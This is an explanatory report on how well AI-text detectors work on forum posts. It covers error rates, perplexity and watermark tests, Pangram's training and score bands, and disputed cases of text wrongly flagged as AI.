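# Detecting AI-generated text in online forums: how reliable detectors are, whom they wrongly flag, and whether people now write like chatbots

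## What detectors are asked to decide, and how their mistakes are counted

AI text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers, editors and some online forums use them. Forums are sites where users post and reply to one another, such as Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Overflow, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Interest in detectors has grown with the amount of AI text online. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of publicly crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

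A detector analyzes only the finished text, without the author's drafts or chat history. Its verdict is therefore an inference from style, and some verdicts will be wrong. How far a forum can rely on them depends on how often they are wrong and on what the forum wants to know.

### Why a language model's wording differs from a person's

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "the train was two hours", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which is high for "late", lower for "away" and close to zero for "purple". It picks one, usually from the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of mostly human writing, which produces a base model that can continue any text. They then train it further to answer questions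 and carry out requests, which is called instruction tuning.

AI-generated text differs from average human writing, and instruction tuning seems to be the main reason. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started from 12,000 English texts ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with what the human author wrote next. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, used present participial clauses (", creating a sense of calm") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base versions of Llama 3, a model from Meta, stayed close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions differed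 much more. A simple classifier using only 66 such features mistook 4.2% of the model texts for human writing and 9.8% of the human texts for AI.

Companies have since replaced those models, and the favourite words change, but recognizable habits remain. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked several of the strongest current models to say which company's model had written a text and why. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The explanations linked OpenAI's models to hedged claims and aphorisms, Google's to stacked adjectives and clichés, and Anthropic's to quiet endings and spaced dashes.

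Researchers do not fully agree on how AI-generated text generally differs from human writing, though a detector needs only some difference that recurs. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared eight models across five kinds of text and found AI-generated writing consistently higher in lexical diversity, the variety of words within a text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people have the larger vocabulary and more varied phrasing. In its larger collection of texts, models produced the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 in the human texts. Both findings may be true, because a single AI post can contain a wide range of words while a thousand AI posts draw on the same range.

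### Who had the ideas, and who chose the words

A text has wording, and it also has ideas: the claims, events and order that its author decided on. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, separate the two, because either can come from a person or from a model. That gives four cases, which on a forum might look like this:

- Human ideas in human prose: a user describes in her own words how she repaired a boiler.
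- AI ideas in human prose: a user asks a chatbot for the best arguments against rent control, then closes the window and writes the comment himself.
- Human ideas in AI prose: a user whose English is weak types up her own test results and has a model turn the notes into a post.
- Fully AI text: someone pastes a stranger's question into a chatbot and posts the reply, or runs a script that does so all day.

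Almost any forum will want to know about fully AI text, because no person vouches for the answer. Opinions differ on the two mixed cases. A forum that values first-hand knowledge may welcome the test results, since the knowledge is real even if a chatbot phrased it, and dislike the rent-control comment, which any reader could have got from a chatbot. A forum that cares most about hearing its members' own voices would welcome the comment and dislike the test results.

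Most detectors judge only the prose. One of them is Pangram, a commercial classifier that several forums now use, which was trained on examples of human and AI writing. Rajendhran and colleagues measured how far it ignores where the ideas came from. When models wrote documents from full outlines of human origin, Pangram 4 flagged 92% of them as AI. The researchers also had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. The writers worked in person, which made them less likely to use a model. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of their stories. Fifty stories is a small sample, but the two rates are far apart.

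The distinction became a public argument in August 2026, when Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. The editor of the paper's opinion pages defended the piece, saying it expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Pangram was right about the wording, but its verdict had no bearing on whether the opinion was his.

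AI help with a person's writing also comes in degrees, and no natural line separates a spelling correction from a rewrite. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no consistent definition of what they are trying to detect. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, make the definition explicit with a cut-off, τ. They call a text AI-generated when r, the share of its tokens that a model produced, is at least τ. If a model supplied 60 words of a 200-word comment, and each word counts as one token, r is 0.3. The comment is then correctly labelled AI-generated if τ is 0.1 and human if τ is 0.5.

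Published tests disagree on how much AI editing makes a text count as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model, even in a benchmark whose lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words, while Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after a certain amount of editing. Rajendhran and colleagues still found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of student essays to which a model had made only minor corrections. Those flags are correct on a forum that bans all AI help, but they are false accusations on one that allows proofreading.

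*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for minimal edits still cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56%, which removes much of the first-person voice. But Shan and colleagues found that the statistics that separate AI-generated text from human writing work much less well on text that a model has only edited.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector makes a false positive when it labels a person's post as AI, and a false negative when it labels a model's post as human. Suppose people wrote 80 of a forum's 100 posts, models wrote the other 20, and a detector sorted them as follows.

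| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written posts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human-written posts | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written posts that the detector labels as AI, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written posts that it labels as human, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are AI-written, here 18 of 22, or about 82%.

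The false positive rate is the share of human-written posts that are flagged, not the share of accusations that are wrong. On this forum, the detector wrongly flagged 4 of 80 human-written posts, or 5%, but those 4 posts made up about 18% of its 22 accusations. Precision also changes with the base rate, the share of all posts that are AI-written, even if the detector stays the same. Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. This detector sorted 94 of 100 posts correctly, but a program that labeled every post human would have sorted 80 correctly without detecting any AI text.

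Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector in the example might flag 12 of the AI posts and 1 of the human ones. The false positive rate would fall to 1.25% and precision would rise to 92%, but the false negative rate would rise to 40%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector.

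Developers often set a detector's threshold by running the detector on text known to be human-written and adjusting the threshold until only an acceptable share, commonly 1%, is flagged. This false positive rate holds for writing similar to the calibration text but may not hold for other writing. Visokay and colleagues set a small, openly released version of Pangram to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, and the pattern of errors suggested that site templates were triggering it.

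*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) cautions that a score such as "70% AI" is the detector's output, and that nobody has independently established what proportion of the text a model wrote. Readers can easily mistake such a score for a measurement of the text.

### Why forum posts are hard to judge

Short comments are hard to classify because style shows through repetition, and three lines leave little room for it. "Thanks, reinstalling the driver fixed it" could have come from a person or a model. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector that the company later withdrew, and called it very unreliable below 1,000 characters, or around 170 English words. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and noted that detectors are weakest on the short pages that remained. Geng and Poibeau cite a theoretical argument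 that the problem will grow, because detectors need more text to distinguish human from AI writing as models write more like people.

Some posts contain no evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote them, however long they are. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. The closest equivalents on a forum are terminal commands and standard code snippets, and OpenAI described its classifier as unreliable on code.

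Researchers also test detectors mostly on writing other than forum posts. Desai and colleagues pooled 24 public datasets, largely peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages, with an average text length of 751 words. Only one of the 24 lists Reddit among its sources. However, Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models kept their dense, noun-heavy style even when prompted to match informal writing, so a chatbot's reply may be easier to detect in a casual thread than in an essay.

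Pseudonymity also makes it harder to check who wrote a post. A teacher who doubts an essay can ask the student for the draft history or talk through the argument, but a moderator usually has only a username and a block of text. Users therefore have no easy way to prove they wrote every word, and can falsely deny pasting in a chatbot's reply without risk.

### The ground-truth problem

Counting a detector's false positives requires text that people certainly wrote. Researchers usually use control text published before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots of the web from 2019 to the end of 2021 and counted every flag on them as an error. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already produced some web text by then, but few people used them, and any such text would only make the detectors look slightly worse than they are. As a check, the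 researchers ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged 2.

Old text still needs cleaning before it can serve as a sample of human writing. Desai and colleagues found pre-2022 web snippets with AI-written summaries appended, as well as machine-translated spam, and excluded both from the texts they trusted as human.

Proof is rare for anything newer. Desai and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, as a detector on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and it flagged 0.5% of them. These articles may have been wrongly flagged, or they may be AI articles that Pangram missed, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the journalists worked.

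Researchers can be certain how a text was written if they watch people write, as Rajendhran and colleagues did for their 50 stories, or record the process. Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that logged each edit, each prompt and each reply from the model, and collected just over 350 texts. Both methods are slow, and an essay written for a researcher is very different from a comment written quickly in the middle of an argument. AI text is easier to obtain because researchers can generate as much as they like, but the false negative rate they measure applies to the prompts and models they chose, which may differ from those forum users choose.

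Control text was written before chatbots were common. If people's wording has changed since, a false positive rate measured on 2019 pages may be too low for people posting in 2026, and cleaning the text cannot correct for this.

### From the first detectors to current ones

Detectors did badly in 2023. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reported that GPTZero and ZeroGPT labelled part of the Constitution as AI-generated because its wording appears so often in language models' training data that the models predict it easily. OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

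Trained detectors have since improved greatly. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of fully AI texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts whose human authorship the researchers trusted. Finding no errors in a sample that size is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. One member of the team works at Pangram Labs. Rajendhran and colleagues, an overlapping team with nobody from the company, found that Pangram 4 had a detection rate of 97.3% and a false positive rate of 0.3%, averaged over 19 sets of texts. Most of the documents in these tests were far longer than an ordinary forum comment.

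## Statistical tests: predictable wording and watermarks

Some detectors need no training on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Predictability tests run a text through a language model and measure how closely the text follows the model's predictions. Watermark tests look for a statistical pattern that an AI company has built into its chatbot's choice of words. Anyone can run a predictability test on any text, but these tests perform poorly on forum comments. A watermark can be much stronger evidence, but AI companies let only a few organisations check for one.

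### Perplexity

Anyone with a language model can run it over a finished text and look up the probability it gave to each token the author used. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. If the probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

In the sentence "The train was two hours late again", a model might give "hours" a probability of 1/2, "late" 1/4 and "again" 1/8, if each word counts as one token. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity of these three words is the cube root of 64, which is 4. They are as hard to predict as random picks from four equally likely options. If the last word is "apparently" instead, with a probability of 1/1,000, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20.

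Chatbots mostly pick likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

Tests for predictable wording fail on human writing that is predictable, such as the US Constitution. Much-copied text can have a perplexity close to 1, the lowest possible value, so software licences or song lyrics quoted in a forum post could cause the same error. Formulaic writing causes a milder version of the problem. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note that a limited vocabulary also makes text predictable to a model, which puts people writing in a second language at risk of being wrongly flagged.

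Detectors also mistake AI text for human writing. If someone asks a chatbot for a limerick about medieval drainage, the detector receives only the limerick. Many of its words will be improbable without the request as context, so the limerick may pass as human.

### Allowing for how predictable the text should be

Later tests compare a text's probability with the probability expected for that kind of text. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and compares their probabilities with the original's. Text from a model tends to be more probable than its altered copies, because the model's wording is already likely and most changes make it less so. The difference is smaller for human text. The method is slow because it has to make and score all those copies.

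Fast-DetectGPT, a 2024 successor, needs no copies. At every position in the text, the model has already given probabilities for all the tokens that could have come next. The program uses them to calculate the average log-probability that tokens drawn from the model's own predictions would have had, along with the standard deviation. The score is

d = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

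A high score means that the author chose likely tokens more consistently than random draws from the model would have.

Suppose, for example, that at each of 16 positions the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1 and −2. Tokens drawn at random from this distribution would average −1.5 per position, or −24 in total, with a standard deviation of 2. A text that uses the likeliest token 12 times out of 16 has a total of −20, so it scores (−20 + 24) / 2 = 2. A text that uses it 8 times scores 0.

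A model trained on human text learns roughly how often people use the most likely word, so human writing should score near zero. Chatbots score higher, probably because instruction tuning makes them favour the most likely wording more than people do. Consistent with this, Reinhart and colleagues found that base models write much more like people than instruction-tuned models do.

Comparing a text's log-probability with its expected value helps with formulaic text. A model predicts the words in a list of standard installation steps confidently, so the expected log-probability is also high, and low perplexity alone no longer triggers a flag. Memorised text can still be wrongly flagged. Suppose a model gives each correct word of a famous passage a probability of 99% and a single wrong alternative the other 1%. Random draws would pick the wrong word about 4 times in 400, but the passage always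 has the correct one. Its score over 400 words is 2.0, which is typical of a chatbot.

Binoculars, also from 2024, uses two related models, an observer and a performer. Its score is the log of the text's perplexity under the observer divided by the log of the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable the performer's predictions for the same positions are under the observer. If the log-perplexity is 2.5 and the log cross-perplexity is 3.0, the score is 0.83. Human writing usually scores close to 1 and AI text lower. A post about a rare fish parasite may have high perplexity because the subject makes the next word hard for both models to predict, but then the cross-perplexity is high too, and the score stays about the same.

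### How the scores behave on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested both methods on real forum text. They were studying whether people stopped asking strangers for advice once chatbots could answer, and had to check that AI posts weren't hiding a decline. They first scored 68,260 posts and 56,329 comments from before ChatGPT's release, excluding any under 200 characters. The human posts had an average Fast-DetectGPT score of −0.11 and the comments −0.24, both with a standard deviation of about 1.

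They then picked 300 of the old posts and had four models each write a new post from the real title and a comment replying to the real post, as a user might get by pasting the question into a chatbot. The prompts asked for casual prose in the style of a real Reddit user. The separation is the average score of a model's texts minus the human average. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

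| Generating model | Fast-DetectGPT, posts: separation (AUROC) | Fast-DetectGPT, comments: separation (AUROC) | Binoculars AUROC, posts | Binoculars AUROC, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.48 (0.966) | 1.15 (0.794) | 0.967 | 0.939 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.88 (0.916) | 0.57 (0.664) | 0.963 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.75 (0.889) | 0.32 (0.585) | 0.935 | 0.768 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.56 (0.875) | 0.20 (0.552) | 0.896 | 0.698 |

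GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to detect on every measure, and GLM-5.2, a 2026 release from China, was the hardest. The order does not follow release dates exactly, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out after DeepSeek-V3 but was easier to detect. Newer models may generally have been harder to detect partly because Ibrahim and Zaki ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model from 2021 whose predictions may differ more and more from what current chatbots write.

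A detector with an AUROC of 0.875 can still miss much of the AI-generated text at the low false positive rates a forum would want. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human posts would catch about 55% of GPT-4o's posts and 19% of GLM-5.2's. For comments, the same calculation gives about 8% for GPT-4o and 1% for GLM-5.2, about the same rate at which the detector would wrongly flag people's comments.

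Real comments are probably even harder to classify, because many are much shorter than the 120 to 300 words the prompt asked for. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used Fast-DetectGPT to estimate how much AI text Reddit contains, but scored only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of its 38.1 million comments.

The scores are more useful as averages over many posts. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the average score in 2021–22 with the average in 2024–25, without labelling any individual post as AI. They did this separately for communities that answer practical questions and for hobby communities. A detector that always overscores certain writers does so in both periods, so that error cancels out. The average rose by 0.053 more in the practical communities than in the hobby ones. Dividing this by the separation estimates how much more the share of AI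 posts rose in the practical communities. The result is 0.053 / 2.48, or about 2.1 percentage points, if GPT-4o is typical of the AI text on Reddit, and 0.053 / 1.56, or about 3.4 points, if GLM-5.2 is.

Average detector scores for posts fell in every type of community between the two periods, so without the comparison with hobby communities, Reddit would appear to have become less AI-like after ChatGPT. Even with that comparison, the results for comments were inconsistent. Fast-DetectGPT implied that the share of AI comments in practical communities had fallen by 5.7 points relative to hobby communities, while Binoculars showed almost no change.

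Researchers still use these tests partly because they are fast. Ibrahim and Zaki scored their whole collection with Fast-DetectGPT in about 2.5 hours on a single graphics processor. La Cava and colleagues chose it partly for its speed, and partly because trained classifiers often learn from news and essays and do worse on conversation.

### How a watermark works

A company can watermark text as its model produces it, so that detection doesn't depend on guessing from style. In the simplest version, a secret key and the preceding token determine which tokens are favoured for each new token. Researchers call these tokens green. The company slightly raises the model's probabilities for green tokens, so the model uses them more often than chance would predict. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each point and count how many the text uses.

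Let γ be the share of the vocabulary that is green, T the number of tokens in the text and g the number of those that are green. Someone writing without the key will use about γT green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how far the actual count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 70% of the tokens in a chatbot's reply are green. For a reply of 100 tokens, z = (70 − 50) / √25 = 4. About one unmarked text in 32,000 would score that high by chance. For a reply of 25 tokens, the expected green count is 17.5 and z = (17.5 − 12.5) / √6.25 = 2, which about one unmarked text in 44 would reach. On a forum with thousands of comments a day, a threshold of 2 would wrongly flag many human comments. In this example, z is 0.4 × √T for a reply of T tokens, so doubling z takes four times as much text.

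The systems now in use, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, are subtler. SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the model picks among likely tokens. The model draws several candidates in the usual way, and each gets a score based on the key and the preceding tokens. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score tends to win. The key might favour "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and", but "grey" in another sentence. Because the favoured word changes with the context, no word becomes more common overall.

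Nemecek and colleagues tested how the watermark affects predictability in two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It changed the perplexity of prose by 0.3%, no more than rerunning the same prompt with different random numbers did. The watermark therefore doesn't help a predictability test detect AI-generated text.

Detecting a pattern this faint takes more text than the 70% example suggests. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, Nemecek and colleagues detected the open-source version of SynthID-Text in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's system, textGrain, did better in the company's tests. At the same false positive rate, it detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Two hundred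 tokens is about 150 words, which is long for a forum comment.

Watermarks also work only where the model can choose between words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot influence the next word. Code has the same problem. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, detection on code had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. A watermark would therefore do little to help a programming forum detect AI-written code.

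### False positives in watermark tests

The z-test comes with a calculated false positive rate, which perplexity detectors lack. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that the real rate can be much higher. The calculated rate is an average over all the keys a company might choose, but a company uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the rest flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company using one of the latter keys wrongly flags 10% of human text.

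Such unlucky keys arise because some word pairs, such as those starting with "the", are common in ordinary writing, and a key may happen to put many of them on the green side. If people's writing then averages 55% green tokens instead of 50%, a 400-token human post has an average z of 2. Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys on 12 collections of text, with a target false positive rate of 1%. On the worst collection, 14.7% of the keys for the green-token watermark wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of texts.

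SynthID-Text had a different weakness. Its main detector has no calculated threshold, so operators must set one using sample text, as developers do with ordinary detectors. Dao and colleagues set the threshold on web pages, and it worked on other web pages from the same collection. On Python code, all 1,000 keys failed, and the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. The error rate also grew when the sample text was several years older than the text being tested. The researchers could not examine the detectors that companies run, so they used the published SynthID-Text method and rebuilt textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report.

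For watermarks with a calculated false positive rate, they recommend flagging only results that have at most a 0.0025% chance of occurring in unmarked text, to be confident of a 1% false positive rate. With this stricter threshold, no key they tested had a false positive rate above 1.5%. Detection of the green-token watermark fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% in 1,000-token passages, but it fell more in short ones. The 100-token reply with a z of 4 would narrowly miss this threshold.

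### Which chatbots add one, and who can check

European law has made watermarks common. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, with a transition period for older systems. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and warns that some older ones may not carry a reliable watermark if a developer changes their sampling settings.

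OpenAI has gone less far with watermarking. In October 2026, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that the company planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and let developers elsewhere turn the watermark on. So a ChatGPT reply that an American user pastes into Reddit carries no watermark by default.

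Forum moderators mostly cannot check for these watermarks. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, researchers, news organisations, schools and some businesses. OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector from researchers and expert organisations, and has kept the tool off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Each company has its own key, and no shared service checks for every company's watermark.

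A detected watermark would also not show who came up with the ideas. If a user writes a post in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only fixes the spelling, it chooses too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Failing to detect a watermark is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since the text may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or may have lost its watermark when someone rewrote it.

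## Trained classifiers such as Pangram, and general models used as judges

Most forum moderators cannot check for watermarks, and predictability tests do poorly on comments. Another option is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from many texts labelled as human or AI and then estimates which label fits a new text. One example is Pangram, made by Pangram Labs, a Brooklyn company that has published a fairly detailed account of its methods. In 2026 the strongest general-purpose models also became good enough to do the same job from a written instruction, without special training.

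### How Pangram learns the difference

In *How does Pangram work?*, published on the company's own site, Aerts (2026) compares AI detection to working out who wrote a text. The classifier learns chatbots' style from examples. It doesn't calculate how predictable each word is, so it should not flag a famous document just because language models have memorized it.

Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero (2024), described its training in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. More than half were business and product reviews, and the closest to forum posts were 1 million question-and-answer texts. They set aside about 4 million of the documents for testing.

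For each human text in the training set, a language model then wrote a counterpart on the same topic and about the same length, which Emi and Spero call a mirror. For a three-star restaurant review of 80 words, the prompt asks for a three-star review of the same restaurant in around 80 words. For a student essay, the model first suggests a title and then writes a new essay with that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text, so that the model has to continue in a similar style.

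Mirrors matter because a classifier learns whichever difference most easily separates its two sets of examples. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays about climate change, the classifier could sort them by topic alone, and would then flag any human-written essay about climate change. Emi and Spero removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay" for the same reason.

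The first classifier was trained on about 360,000 texts, 40,000 for each kind of writing. Adding more random examples barely helped, apparently because most were so easy to sort that the classifier learned almost nothing from them. Even with a million examples, accuracy never passed 98%, so the classifier still mislabelled at least one text in 50.

Emi and Spero then searched for difficult examples, a step called hard-negative mining. They ran the first classifier over the whole pool of human texts and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI. They took up to 10,000 of these from each kind of writing, generated a mirror for each, and added the texts and their mirrors to the training set. They then retrained the classifier, repeating the process until it stopped improving.

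Suppose the first classifier flags as AI a person's review that reads "Great kettle, arrived quickly, would recommend to anyone looking for a reliable product". The next training set contains that review, labelled human, and a chatbot's review of the same kettle, labelled AI. Both are bland, so the classifier has to learn a subtler difference between them.

The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on human texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of training. These texts came from the same collections as the training data, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of writing. To test this, they left all email out of the training pool. The false positive rate on email was 6.6% before the mining, and they report it afterwards as zero in one place and 0.8% in another. A rate of 0.8% would be 40 times the 0.02% average for familiar kinds of writing.

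Forum comments may also be somewhat unfamiliar to the classifier. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for a later version, describes the human training text as mostly long-form prose. According to the same document, the company tuned that version to make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative, so Pangram misses more AI text than it would if both mistakes counted equally.

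### Long texts and edited texts

Pangram 3.1, released in January 2026, accepts texts of 75 words or more, but the classifier can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 770 words. For longer texts, the program works in steps:

1. It cuts the text into overlapping windows of a fixed size and scores each one.
2. Where a score is uncertain, or neighbouring windows get different labels, it scores smaller windows to find the boundary between human and AI passages.
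3. It converts the window scores into a score for each sentence, and joins neighbouring sentences with similar scores into one passage.
4. It removes outliers and gives each passage a label and a confidence level.

Emi and colleagues put the resolution of this method at about 75 words, so Pangram 3.1 cannot pick out a single chatbot sentence added to a post. Most comments fit into a single window, so the classifier scores each one as a whole.

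Windows are useful when human and AI passages alternate, but not when a chatbot has polished a paragraph that a person wrote, because both contributed to every sentence. Pangram 3.0, released in December 2025, was the first version to deal with such text. To train it, Pangram had three models edit human texts, including news, reviews and Reddit writing prompts, according to 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". Because the company had the originals, it could label each edited version with the amount of AI editing it contained. The training set, which also included a fully AI-generated mirror of each text, had 60,000 examples.

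The resulting score runs from 0 for fully human text to 1 for fully AI text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for the May 2026 version, divides it into four bands. The descriptions in the right-hand column come from Emi and colleagues.

| Score | Label | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Human | No AI help, or very little |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted | Corrected spelling and grammar, new phrasing, translation |
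| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted | Added details, a changed tone or a new structure |
| 0.75 and above | AI | Text straight from a chatbot, or a person's text that a chatbot has largely rewritten |

The company chose the bands, and Spero, its chief executive, called drawing the exact line between them "more of an art than a science". Pangram 3.1 required more AI help than Pangram 3.0 before it labelled a text lightly assisted. When the labels were new, free users saw lightly assisted text as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated", so two people could get different labels for the same post depending on whether they paid.

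### What Pangram 4 and 4.1 changed

Pangram Labs released Pangram 4 on 29 July 2026. The new model is six times larger than the old one, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), and the company withdrew Pangram 3 at the end of September. *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026) goes through the model card, in which the company describes how the detector works and where it is unreliable.

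The main change is that Pangram 4 estimates whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It processes text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and averages the estimates for tokens that fall in more than one window. It also estimates how much AI involvement each window contains overall and whether the window mixes human and AI text. A statistical method called a conditional random field then uses these estimates to find the most likely sequence of labels for the whole text. Neighbouring words usually have the same author, so two AI-looking words in a human paragraph will rarely get their own label. Finally, the program rounds the labels to whole sentences, with a minimum passage of about two sentences.

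Pangram 4's verdict on a whole document depends on the share of its characters under each label. The verdict is "Human" if at least 90% of the text is human, "AI" if at least 80% is AI-generated, and "Mixed" otherwise. If a user writes 350 words and pastes in 50 from a chatbot, about 12% of the post is AI-generated, and the correct verdict is "Mixed". With 30 pasted words in a 400-word post, the verdict would be "Human" even if Pangram labelled every sentence correctly.

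Pangram 4 also estimates whether someone has used a humanizer on a text, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. It reports this estimate separately, and the estimate does not affect the main verdict.

The company has published less about what changed in Pangram 4.1, the version that Desai and colleagues tested. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the 4.1 model card puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, whereas Pangram 3.1 counted translation as light assistance. Earlier, in May 2026, Pangram reported that version 3.3 flagged slightly more human writing that had been through Google Translate. A forum where many members write in one language and post in another should therefore be careful with Pangram's verdicts on those members' posts.

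### What "100% AI" means

A Pangram result of "100% AI" means that the detector assigned all of the text to the AI category, not that it is 100% certain. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complained in July 2026 that many readers confuse the two. A reader had accused deBoer of using AI for part of an old essay, and Pangram had labelled that part, about 300 words long, 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer denied using AI and ran the whole essay of about 5,000 words through the detector, which labelled it 100% human, also with high confidence. Shorter pieces of the flagged passage were also labelled 100% human.

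These results contradict one another, probably because of how Pangram 3 divided up text. It scored the passage alone when the passage was submitted separately, but within the essay it scored the passage in windows that included surrounding text, then removed outliers. A user can therefore get a different verdict on a comment by pasting in only part of it.

DeBoer also tested whether the percentage measured the share of AI text by adding 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words from a 2017 article. The combined text was 23% AI-generated, but Pangram scored it as 100% AI. In dozens of similar trials, every result was 0% or 100%. The 71 added words were below the 75-word resolution given in the documentation, and the whole text was short enough to fit in one window. Pangram 4 labels much shorter passages, so it should produce more mixed results. However, Utomo notes that a paragraph's label still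 depends on the text around it. Comments of three or four sentences have room for only one or two passages, so most will probably still score 0% or 100%.

Pangram 4 also gives each passage an AI-assistance score, which is easy to misread as a probability:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

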